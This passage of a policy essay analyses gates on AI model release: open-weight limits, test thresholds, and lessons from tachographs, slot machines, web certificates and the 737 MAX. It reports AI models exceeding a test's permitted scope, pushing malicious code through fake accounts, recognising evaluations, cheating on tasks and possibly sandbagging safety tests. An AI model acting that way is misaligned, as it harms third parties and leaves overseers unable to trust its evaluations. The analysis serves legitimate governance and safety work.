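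A gate works by withholding something the user needs, such as a session on a server, a decryption key, or a hospital's agreement to install an update. Someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can run it without any of these. If an authority later revoked its approval, nothing on the user's machine would check for the revocation, and the user could delete any program that did. Even if a worldwide campaign removed 9,999 of 10,000 copies, the owner of the remaining copy could make more.

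The EU's power of recall has the same limit. The Commission could request that Z.ai stop offering the model in Europe, but Z.ai cannot retrieve copies already downloaded. Governments also cannot rely on a shortage of suitable machines. Stanger describes a chip from Nvidia and Microsoft, due in laptops this autumn, that can run a model with 120 billion parameters at home. Larger models need bigger machines, but any company can rent them.

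A gate on open-weight models has to act before the weights are published, and the developer's own government is best placed to enforce it. China could have stopped Z.ai from publishing. However, China's filing requirement applies to services offered to the public, and uploading weights for download isn't clearly such a service. The American framework reportedly covers only closed models. If a developer offers a hosted service first and publishes the weights later, officials can see how people misuse the model while the developer can still withdraw it.

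A gate on actions still works after a developer publishes a model's weights. The German hospital's server would reject an unsigned update from GLM-5.3 just as it would reject one from GPT-6 Cyber. States worried about open models have good reason to put their checks at hospitals, banks and power stations as well as at AI companies.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. The gap can vary by capability, so a gate on cyber capabilities would need a measurement of the gap in those capabilities. CAISSI has evaluated two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it could measure this gap.

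### The time a gate buys

Defenders of a gate can reply that a few months are worth having. Let *d* be the time for which the gate keeps a closed model from the public, and *L* the time until an open model can do the same things. Then:

*time bought* = min(*d*, *L*)

Suppose *L* is six months, and that during the delay a group of approved defenders uses the closed model to fix a fifth of the remaining security holes each month. They would have fixed 20% after one month and about 74% after six. Withholding the closed model for a year would still give them a head start of no more than six months, because after that attackers could use the open model while ordinary defenders were still waiting for the closed one.

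The benefit depends on what happens during the delay. If hospitals take a year to install patches, many of the vulnerabilities will remain when the open-weight model is released. A delay helps even less if defenders don't get early access, though it does give the developer time to improve its safeguards.

A gate may also change *L*. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, so restricting access to the best closed models could slow developers who do this. But customers who can't get a closed model may pay for help running an open one, which would speed up the open model's developers.

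The main argument against a gate is that it drives people to models without one. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, appeared four days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Canadian programmer who had just lost Fable 5 could have downloaded it and used it without Anthropic's classifiers or monitoring. No good figure exists for how many people did so. Most of them probably did no harm by switching, but a criminal who switched would have escaped everyone who might have noticed what he was doing.

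Both replies can be right, depending on the capability. If no open model can yet find a certain kind of security hole, a delay of a few months with early access for defenders seems well worthwhile. If GLM-5.3 can already find it, refusing a closed model mostly penalises people who obey the rules. An authority should have to test the best open models before each refusal and repeat the test while the refusal lasts. A refusal could lapse automatically once an open model reached the same score, but officials would need to be sure the score measured the danger they feared.

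### Recognising each other's decisions

If every country ran its own gate, developers would face dozens of evaluations of the same model. Governments could reduce this by recognising each other's test reports, each other's decisions, or both.

Test reports are easier to accept across borders. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, bodies on one side can test certain products, such as telecoms equipment, against the other side's rules. Similarly, CAISI could test GPT-6 Cyber against a European list of risks, and the Commission would still decide. The British and American institutes have already run tests together, and an international network publishes advice on measuring AI systems. But the Commission can't rely on an American test without knowing what it measured, and the American benchmarks are classified.

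Recognising decisions would require much more trust. The EU would have to admit a model because an American official had signed for it, even if the two governments disagreed about acceptable risk. After June, the EU would also have reason to fear that the US government might withdraw the signature without explanation.

Sharing a key among governments would avoid dependence on any one of them. Das describes an arrangement in which a company and a public authority must both approve a gate's rules, but he doesn't propose a treaty or name participating states. If any three of five governments could authorise a release, two could be outvoted. Those two would still want to refuse hosted access in their own territory, and there is no technical reason to stop them. A local refusal is useless for published weights, so the joint decision would have to bind everyone. A sensible division would use national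 gates for hosted models and a shared key for releasing weights.

The diplomatic proposals are more modest. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports the initiative despite American resistance to international regulation. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected it to take time. Uuk's later newsletter doesn't mention shared keys in connection with either plan.

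The United States would give up the most under a shared key, because it can already stop American developers by itself. It might accept one if China put its developers under the same key, since the United States has no other way to stop Z.ai from publishing its next model. An agreement without China could still govern GPT-6 Cyber, but not Z.ai's GLM models.

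## Can test results decide a release automatically?

Whether one government holds the signing key or five share it, somebody has to turn evidence about a model into a yes or a no. The simplest arrangement would leave that to the gate. An authority would set a capability threshold for each danger, a level of ability above which a model counts as too risky to release, and the gate would apply one rule:

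*release if and only if* every test score < its threshold

An automatic release rule works only if each test score reflects the danger it is meant to measure and competent people accept the thresholds. The dangers in current proposals are mostly cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and AI that automates AI research.

### Four risks and their thresholds

Tests of cyberattack ability are the most developed. Evaluators give a model vulnerable software or a simulated company network and count how often it breaks in. In its August announcement, OpenAI said a model reaches Critical, its highest level, if it can find and exploit unknown security holes of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the general goal. The definition includes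 no score, and people would have to interpret "many", "hardened" and "new".

The available scores also vary by test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular, an outside testing company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that blocked any model scoring above 50% would block Astra on the first test and release it on the other three. OpenAI rated the model Critical and still released it with safeguards, so even an agreed rating doesn't determine whether a model is released.

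For biological weapons, evaluators can ask questions about laboratory work or compare how people perform with and without the model, but they can't let anyone finish a weapon. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its High threshold at "meaningful" help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy refers to significant help for people with basic technical training. The two are similar, but neither gives a number.

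An authority could set a threshold, such as a doubling of novices' success rate on a harmless substitute task. If 10% succeed without the model, a trial would need about 400 people, half of them using the model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Someone would then have to judge how far results on the substitute task apply to real weapons.

To assess loss of control, evaluators stage situations in which a model could deceive its users or evade monitoring. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a new set of tests, but this comparison does not provide a pass mark. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the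 Hugging Face attack, adds that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment tests.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a numerical threshold for automated AI research. One way a model can reach the Critical level is by speeding up development so that a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The developer could confirm this only after months of using the model internally, which is late for a decision about release.

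Earlier measurements are less clear. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

Evaluators also disagree about whether models have crossed this kind of threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations,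 and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other evaluators can't try to settle the disagreement.

### The cyber range that every run solved

The clearest recent result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). With the security firm SpecterOps, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network on which people or models practise attacks). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to find out whether a model could, by itself, discover and exploit a route into a company network when nobody had deliberately planted one.

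AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI released Sol and GPT-6 Astra to the public only eight weeks apart. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and the results on earlier ranges come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

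| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
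| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

No model had finished even The Last Ones before April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve runs, which is enough to show that it can do so reliably. If its true success rate were 75%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. A rule against releasing any model that solves Zero Energy more than half the time would therefore clearly apply to it.

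People would still have to interpret the results. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so it measured what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI still concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. That seems reasonable, since the models had to find their own way through a well-designed network. But a program that only counted successes would have recorded the same twelve successes even if the error had given the models access to the whole network.

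An automatic gate would also need results before launch. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results about two weeks after OpenAI launched it. Success rates on the range also can't distinguish a stronger model from the current ones, which already succeed every time.

### Low risk, weak evidence

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk this poses in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

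Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

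Suppose a release gate had a field marked "external reviewer agrees that risk is low". METR would answer yes, and the gate would open. The important part of the review is METR's reason for agreeing, because an argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker with each stronger model. A signed finding should therefore include its reason and lapse when that reason no longer holds.

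Anthropic's own argument is just as hard to turn into a score. The *Risk Report* (2026) supports the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" with four narrower claims, two that it is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they rest on separate evidence, but they add little to each other if they could all be wrong for the same reason. No formula in the gate could determine which of these is true of the four claims.

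METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in the spring. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research very low, partly based on a survey of model use. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It still accepted the conclusion, because further tests had shown limits to Claude Opus 4.6 and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any key field. When METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on sabotage by the same model in March, it also based its confidence partly on weeks of public use.

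This kind of evidence doesn't exist before a first release, so a gate can't use it then. That is a good argument for releasing a model to a small group first, under a permission that expires, and using the results of that release in the next decision.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it knows this, its score will overstate how well it behaves otherwise. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

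An AISI test in July shows how hard it is to separate awareness from good behaviour. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

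Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Awareness can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior, because AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce its attacks.

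The two explanations call for opposite decisions at the gate, although the score is identical. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in one test in 10,000, a hundred times less often than in real use. Running more tests would make their estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate.

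Cheating can distort scores in either direction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that report, says that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If a model passed 50 of 100 tasks but cheated on 8 of those 50 (16%), its score without cheating would be 42. A gate with a threshold of 45 would then block the model for an ability it hadn't shown.

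A model that cheats on a safety test looks safer than it is, which is more dangerous than a test that overstates the model's risk. This is a realistic worry, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have acted mainly to fool their scorer. Evaluators can read transcripts to find cheating, but then the score depends on how they interpret them.

### Three million tests without a failure

Even an honest model that never noticed a test would be hard to certify as safe. Let *p* be the chance that it fails in any one test. The chance of no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

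(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, *which gives* *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one fails. One in a million is not a strict standard, because it would allow 1,000 failures a day at a billion acts a day.

Running 3 million tests is affordable for short questions, since they would cost $30,000 at one cent each. For long tasks, 3 million runs would cost about $500 million and take more than six months with 10,000 copies working in parallel, based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time on Zero Energy.

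The larger difficulty is that the formula assumes independent tests. Nobody writes 3 million different scenarios by hand. Suppose evaluators write 1,000 and have a program produce 3,000 variants of each. A model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others too, so each extra variant adds little information. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *r* measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. Even with *r* at only 0.1:

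3,000,000 / (1 + 2,999 × 0.1) ≈ 10,000 *effective tests*

The bound is then about three in 10,000, which is 300 times worse than one in a million. Similarly, the twelve runs on Zero Energy were all on one network, so they are much better evidence about that network than about company networks in general.

The formula also assumes that the tests are representative, meaning that they resemble real use in the right proportions. When they aren't, even a huge number of runs can be misleading, as Anthropic's search for break-ins shows. The seven runs it found amount to about one in 70 million of the transcripts searched. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for possible internet access. When AISI deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, the model overstepped in about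 one run in five. The two counts cover different tasks and kinds of misconduct, but much of the gap is surely because few of the searched runs gave the model an opportunity to overstep.

Attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose their requests at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard, an ordinary user will probably never type it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and pass it on. For everyone who has that prompt, the failure rate may be close to 100%. Amazon's researchers, for example, got round Fable 5's safeguards despite thousands of hours of testing before its release.

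When a developer finds a failure, it will normally retrain the model or adjust the safeguards, then run the tests again. This is good practice, but the second run is no longer a fair test, because the developer made those changes in response to the same questions. An authority could keep secret tests in reserve, though each use would reveal something about them.

### What the gate can check and what people must sign

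If OpenAI applies to release a new version of GPT-6 Cyber, software can decide the parts of the application that don't require judging how dangerous the model is. People must decide the rest and take personal responsibility for their decisions.

| The gate can check | A person must judge |
|---|---|
| The tests ran on this exact model with these safeguard settings | Whether a difference between the tested and released versions matters |
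| Every required test ran the required number of times | Whether the tests resemble what users and attackers will do |
| A score is above or below a number fixed in advance | Whether the model cheated or recognised the test |
| The certifier's signature is valid and has not expired | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and for which customers |

Let *C* be the certifier's signed record of the tests and *F* an official's signed findings. The gate would then apply this rule:

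*release if and only if* the signatures on *C* and *F* are valid, *and* digest(*model and safeguards*) = digest(*C*), *and* *C* lists every required test, *and* today ≤ expiry(*C*), *and* *F* refers to this *C* and contains a favourable finding on each of the four risks

The gate's only information about the tests would come from the certifier's record or from attestation by the machine that ran them. The gate could detect a missing test but not a badly designed one. A separate problem is that the certifier might lose its income if it reported a bad result.

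Requiring the tested and released versions to be identical is stricter than current practice. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the gate would reject the record of that test if OpenAI had changed the weights at all before the launch. An official could sign a finding that the difference doesn't matter, but repeating the test may be easier. Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, and they can run at the same time.

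The official's findings should be specific enough for somebody to challenge later. For the cyber risk, a finding might state that the model can break into hardened networks, that only vetted customers will have access, and that the official relied on named tests of the safeguards. If criminals got the model's help through a vetted account, investigators could use the finding to see which assumptions had been wrong, which they couldn't do if the official had only signed under "acceptable".

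### Should a bad score stop a release by itself?

The best argument for automatic thresholds is that people hesitate and give in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and an automatic gate could block the release a few minutes later. In June, by contrast, people at OpenAI let a cyber test continue after an alarm. An official who has to refuse a launch faces a company with customers waiting, and perhaps a minister who wants the country to stay ahead. A threshold set before anyone knows whose model it will stop is harder to change under pressure, and it applies equally to favoured and disliked companies.

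The case for letting test results decide automatically is persuasive for refusals and much less so for approvals. A dozen successful break-ins are strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but a dozen failures are weak evidence that it lacks one. If a model failed in all of ten runs, its true success rate could still be about 26%, and a model that recognised the test might have held back. A bad score could therefore block a release automatically, but approval should require signed findings as well as a good score.

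Under such a rule, companies and officials could still put pressure on the people who choose the tests and thresholds. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. It may have had good reasons, but an automatic rule that used the developer's thresholds would have changed too. Changes should require a separate decision, with published reasons, and should not apply to a model already under review.

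An automatic stop will also block some models by mistake. A threshold on ExploitBench would block every model as strong as Astra, including one no more dangerous than models already on sale. Officials would need the power to lift the stop quickly, provided they gave their reasons in a signed statement. GPT-6 Cyber would need that procedure from the start, since it would cross any sensible cyber threshold. Officials would then have to decide whether to give signed approval for supplying it to the firm that tests hospital networks.

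## What do other machine-enforced licences show?

Officials in other industries were signing permissions for machines to check long before anyone proposed a release gate for AI. Lorries in the EU carry a tachograph, which records how long the driver has been at the wheel. Its records count as valid only because a chain of public authorities has vouched for its cryptographic key. A slot machine in Nevada becomes unplayable if its software fails a check. Browsers warn users away from websites that lack a valid certificate. Aircraft certification differs from these because no machine enforces it, so an uncertified airliner is still physically able to fly. It is useful mainly as evidence of what can happen when an authority lets a manufacturer check its own product.

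| | EU tachographs | Nevada slot machines | Web certificates | US airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the licence controls | Which devices produce valid driving records | Which software a machine runs | Which sites a browser accepts as genuine | Which aircraft types carry passengers |
| Who decides | National approval authorities | Gaming Control Board or Gaming Commission | Certificate authorities, mostly private | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
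| Who tests or certifies | Security evaluators and official laboratories | Registered private laboratories | Outside auditors | The FAA and the manufacturer's own staff |
| Who holds the root key | European Commission | No single key; the Board keeps a list of approved devices | Each authority has its own; browser makers choose which to accept | Nobody; the certificate is a legal document |
| Main failure | Valid signatures on false measurements | A corrupt inspector | At least 531 rogue certificates | Two crashes of an approved aircraft |

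### The tachograph and the magnet

Lorry drivers in the EU may normally drive for nine hours a day. According to Thales, a company that works on tachographs, people tamper with the devices mainly so that drivers can drive for longer than the law allows.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) describes three levels of keys. A single European private key, under the Commission's authority, signs the public key of each national authority. The national authority certifies the key of each device, and the device signs its own records. An inspector's equipment can then apply one rule:

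*accept the record if and only if* the European key verifies the national key, *and* the national key verifies the device's key, *and* the device's key verifies the record

The EU's tachograph system is probably the closest existing model for a gate that several states share. Its root authority, run by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also checks the national authorities. The Centre's letter *Approval NL Policy digital and smart tachographs* (2025) approves a new Dutch policy and then says the Centre is ready to serve the organisations that work under it. But the whole system depends on the root authority's key. Anyone who stole it could certify a fake national authority, and every device that authority vouched for would look genuine.

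The system took eight years to build. The EU passed the underlying regulation in 1998, the first version of the Joint Research Centre's *Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy* came out in 2004, and digital tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles in 2006. The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) lists five versions of the device that inspectors now have to deal with.

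The keys protect a record only once the device has signed it. The device detects the lorry's movement through a sensor on the gearbox. If a driver who has already driven for nine hours puts a magnet on the sensor and drives for two more, the sensor registers no movement. The device then records two hours of rest and signs the false record, which passes verification with all three keys.

Lawmakers responded by adding a second source of evidence. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) introduced a "smart" tachograph that records the vehicle's position at certain points in the working day. Inspectors can then spot a problem if, for example, a lorry moved 150 kilometres during a rest period. The regulation also provides for detecting possible manipulation remotely, so that inspectors can choose which lorries to stop. Drivers could also try to fake the satellite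 signal, so the newest devices can use a service that authenticates signals from Galileo, the EU's satellite system.

More checks also produce more alarms to interpret. In 2018 the European Commission changed how the devices store clock corrections so that inspectors could tell possible tampering from ordinary maintenance.

Thales, which sells digital tachographs, reports that they made manipulation much more difficult. That is plausible, but nobody can count the successful manipulations from the records, because a good one looks like a normal rest. For a release gate, the equivalent of the magnet would be a safety test in which the model deliberately underperformed. The certifier would sign an accurate account of a misleading result, so the gate would need evidence from a source the model couldn't influence in the same way.

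### Slot machines and the exact version

Nevada had 149,367 slot devices in June 2025, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Board Informational Report* (2026). The state controls which software they run, using a method similar to the release record OpenAI would need for each version of GPT-6 Cyber.

Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), a manufacturer can't distribute a new gaming device for play until the state has approved it or ordered a field test. Private laboratories do much of the testing. The manufacturer pays the laboratory, but nobody at the laboratory may have a financial interest in a manufacturer or help to design a game. An outside body must also accredit the laboratory, unless the laboratory tests only games played without machines.

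When the Board's own laboratory evaluates a new device, it sends the manufacturer an explanation of how the device works. The manufacturer must correct the explanation or confirm it under penalty of perjury. The laboratory can't include its view on approval in the explanation. It recommends approval or denial separately, and the Board's chair or the Commission then decides.

The machine then enforces the decision. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require it to calculate a digest of its software whenever it starts, and to block any program that isn't an authentic copy of the approved one. Inspectors can also demand a digest at any time and compare it with the state's records. Casinos can make the same comparison with the Board's *Hash Verifier*, a program with a database of approved and unapproved versions.

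Some machines run games from a central server. If such a machine loses its connection, it must become unplayable, but the player must still be able to collect the money in it. A gate on GPT-6 Cyber could fail closed in a similar way, by refusing new work while letting the hospital tester save the results of earlier work.

Under the rules, a manufacturer normally needs written approval to change a device, but the chair can approve an urgent change orally to prevent cheating or a malfunction. The manufacturer then has 15 days to submit a written request.

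The state needs few employees to do all this. The Board's technology division has six engineers, four auditors and five technicians. They review about 2,000 new or modified products a year, or eight per working day, and inspect every licensed location at least once every three years. The private laboratories make this workload possible. The state also had time to develop the system, adopting Regulation 14 in 1989 and adding the rules on private laboratories in 2012.

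So verifying an exact version is possible, even on many machines in other people's buildings. A frontier developer releases far fewer versions than Nevada's manufacturers do, which should make this part of a release gate easier.

The system's most embarrassing failure was caused by a Board employee, Ronald Harris, who worked in Las Vegas in the early 1990s, when inspectors used laptops to check slot machines. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, he secretly wrote a program for those laptops. When an inspector connected one to a slot machine, the program installed code that paid a jackpot after a particular sequence of coins, so honest inspectors could spread the cheat unknowingly during routine checks.

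Harris also found a way to predict the results of certain poker and keno machines without altering them. A digest would not have exposed this, because the machines ran the approved software. Officers caught him only after his partner won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots but didn't know the full amount.

An AI authority's testing tools would need an independent check, ideally by people who don't work for the authority, and should be able to read a model's files without changing them.

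### DigiNotar and the public logs

A web certificate ties a site's name to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority. Browsers have used these certificates since the mid-1990s. A browser accepts a certificate for any site from any authority on its list, so any one of those authorities can issue a certificate for Google's site without Google knowing.

This is the reverse of a threshold key, because a single bad signature is enough. Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities and each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is:

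1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Adding authorities makes the whole system weaker, even if each new one is as careful as the others.

The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar failed in 2011. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that an intruder got into DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June. By 1 July he had reached the servers that issued certificates. These had no direct connection to the internet, so he tunnelled through other computers he had taken over. He issued his first rogue certificate on 10 July.

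DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key, in a physically secure room. Staff activated the keys with smartcards, and on some servers the keys appear to have stayed active so that routine lists could go out automatically. The intruder therefore didn't need to steal the keys, because anyone who controlled those servers could have the module sign their own certificates. DigiNotar had almost no records of when its staff had used the cards.

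A release gate therefore needs hardware that both protects the authority's key and signs a token only if the right people have approved that particular token.

Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not establish the full number, because DigiNotar had stored most of its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and he had tampered with the logs. Attackers used one certificate, for Google's sites, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

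The main technical response to the breach was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google engineers developed. Operators can only add entries to a log. Each new summary digest depends on all the earlier entries, so anyone who kept an old digest can detect a deletion. Google can search the logs for certificates in its own name and notice any it never ordered. Chrome has required new certificates to appear in these logs since 2018, seven years after the breach.

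A corrupt or careless authority can still sign, but a log makes secret signatures much harder to use, as long as the browser requires a log entry and somebody reads the log. A release gate could likewise reject any token that wasn't in a public log. Each entry could be a digest, so that competitors wouldn't learn which hospital had bought GPT-6 Cyber. The authority's own auditors could still ask for the document behind each entry, which would make it easier to spot a permission that no official remembered signing.

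### An aircraft that met the rules

The US government has certified aircraft types since 1927, and the FAA can draw on many accident investigations. The FAA still approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020), MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading caused MCAS to push the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down more than 20 times before the crew lost control. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 about six minutes after take-off.

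The FAA delegates some of its aircraft checks to manufacturers under a programme that Congress requires, so employees assess their own company's product. A preliminary House report, quoted by Good Morning America, found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training.

This classification matters more than the delegation itself, because a regulator with limited staff will concentrate on whatever is classed as new and dangerous, and Boeing influenced that classification. A release gate would have the same weakness if the developer decided which updates were significant enough to need new permission. Anthropic currently judges for itself whether a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

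People who studied the 737 MAX crashes disagreed about how much to change the certification system. The House committee's majority staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the press release *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended the system and warned that radical changes could undermine the collaboration and expertise behind decades of safe flying.

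The experts have a point, because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any inspector, and the FAA would need a staff like Boeing's to repeat all their work. The same is true of AI developers and their models. This is a reason to let the manufacturer gather evidence, but it doesn't justify letting the manufacturer choose which evidence an outsider examines.

The House report also called the 737 MAX a "compliant" aircraft. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, told reporters that it was "compliant and not safe, and people died". Khan compared Anthropic's proposed law with aviation regulation, but even in aviation a product can meet a written standard that doesn't cover the danger.

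### How long does it take to withdraw approval?

Nevada's gambling regulators can act quickly. When they learned that a programmer had planted a flaw in electronic bingo software to let himself play games he hadn't paid for, they pulled more than 3,000 hand-held units out of service in one night, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Software flaw could have allowed man to cheat at bingo*. That was over 90% of the company's units in the state. All the units were in licensed halls, which had to obey the regulators.

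State law also requires the chair to give reasons when revoking approval of a device, and it lets the manufacturer appeal to the Board, then the Commission, and finally a court. The revocation stays in force during the appeal. But a slot machine checks only that its program is an authentic copy, so a revoked program could still pass until somebody removed it. The database that casinos consult is updated about once a week, which could add to the delay. An expiring token avoids both problems, provided the machine keeps checking the date.

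DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July 2011 and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about. It missed the one for Google, which somebody published on 28 August, 40 days later. On 1 September the company changed the service that browsers use to check whether a certificate has been revoked, so that it no longer reported any of the rogue ones as valid. This didn't protect users of some older browsers, which never checked the service.

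Nobody could list every rogue certificate, so browser makers had to reject everything DigiNotar had issued, including certificates for Dutch government services. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the disruption. DigiNotar went bankrupt after the attack, which, according to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, it had failed to report promptly to its customers or the government.

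The delay in grounding the 737 MAX was in the FAA's decision. The second crash came 132 days after the first. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft in between, but it acted only three days after the second crash, when China and the EU had already done so. The aircraft returned to service in the United States about 20 months later.

A drill would probably have exposed some of the causes of delay in these cases, such as DigiNotar's incomplete records and the lack of replacements for Dutch government certificates, though the cases don't prove that it would have prevented the harm. A drill for a release gate should therefore cover the loss of a certifier as well as the recall of a model. The authority would announce, as an exercise, that it no longer trusted one certifier's signatures. It would then find out how many models depended on them, who could retest those models, and which hospitals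 would lose access in the meantime. If there were only one certifier, officials would be under great pressure to keep trusting it.

### What Nevada can calculate

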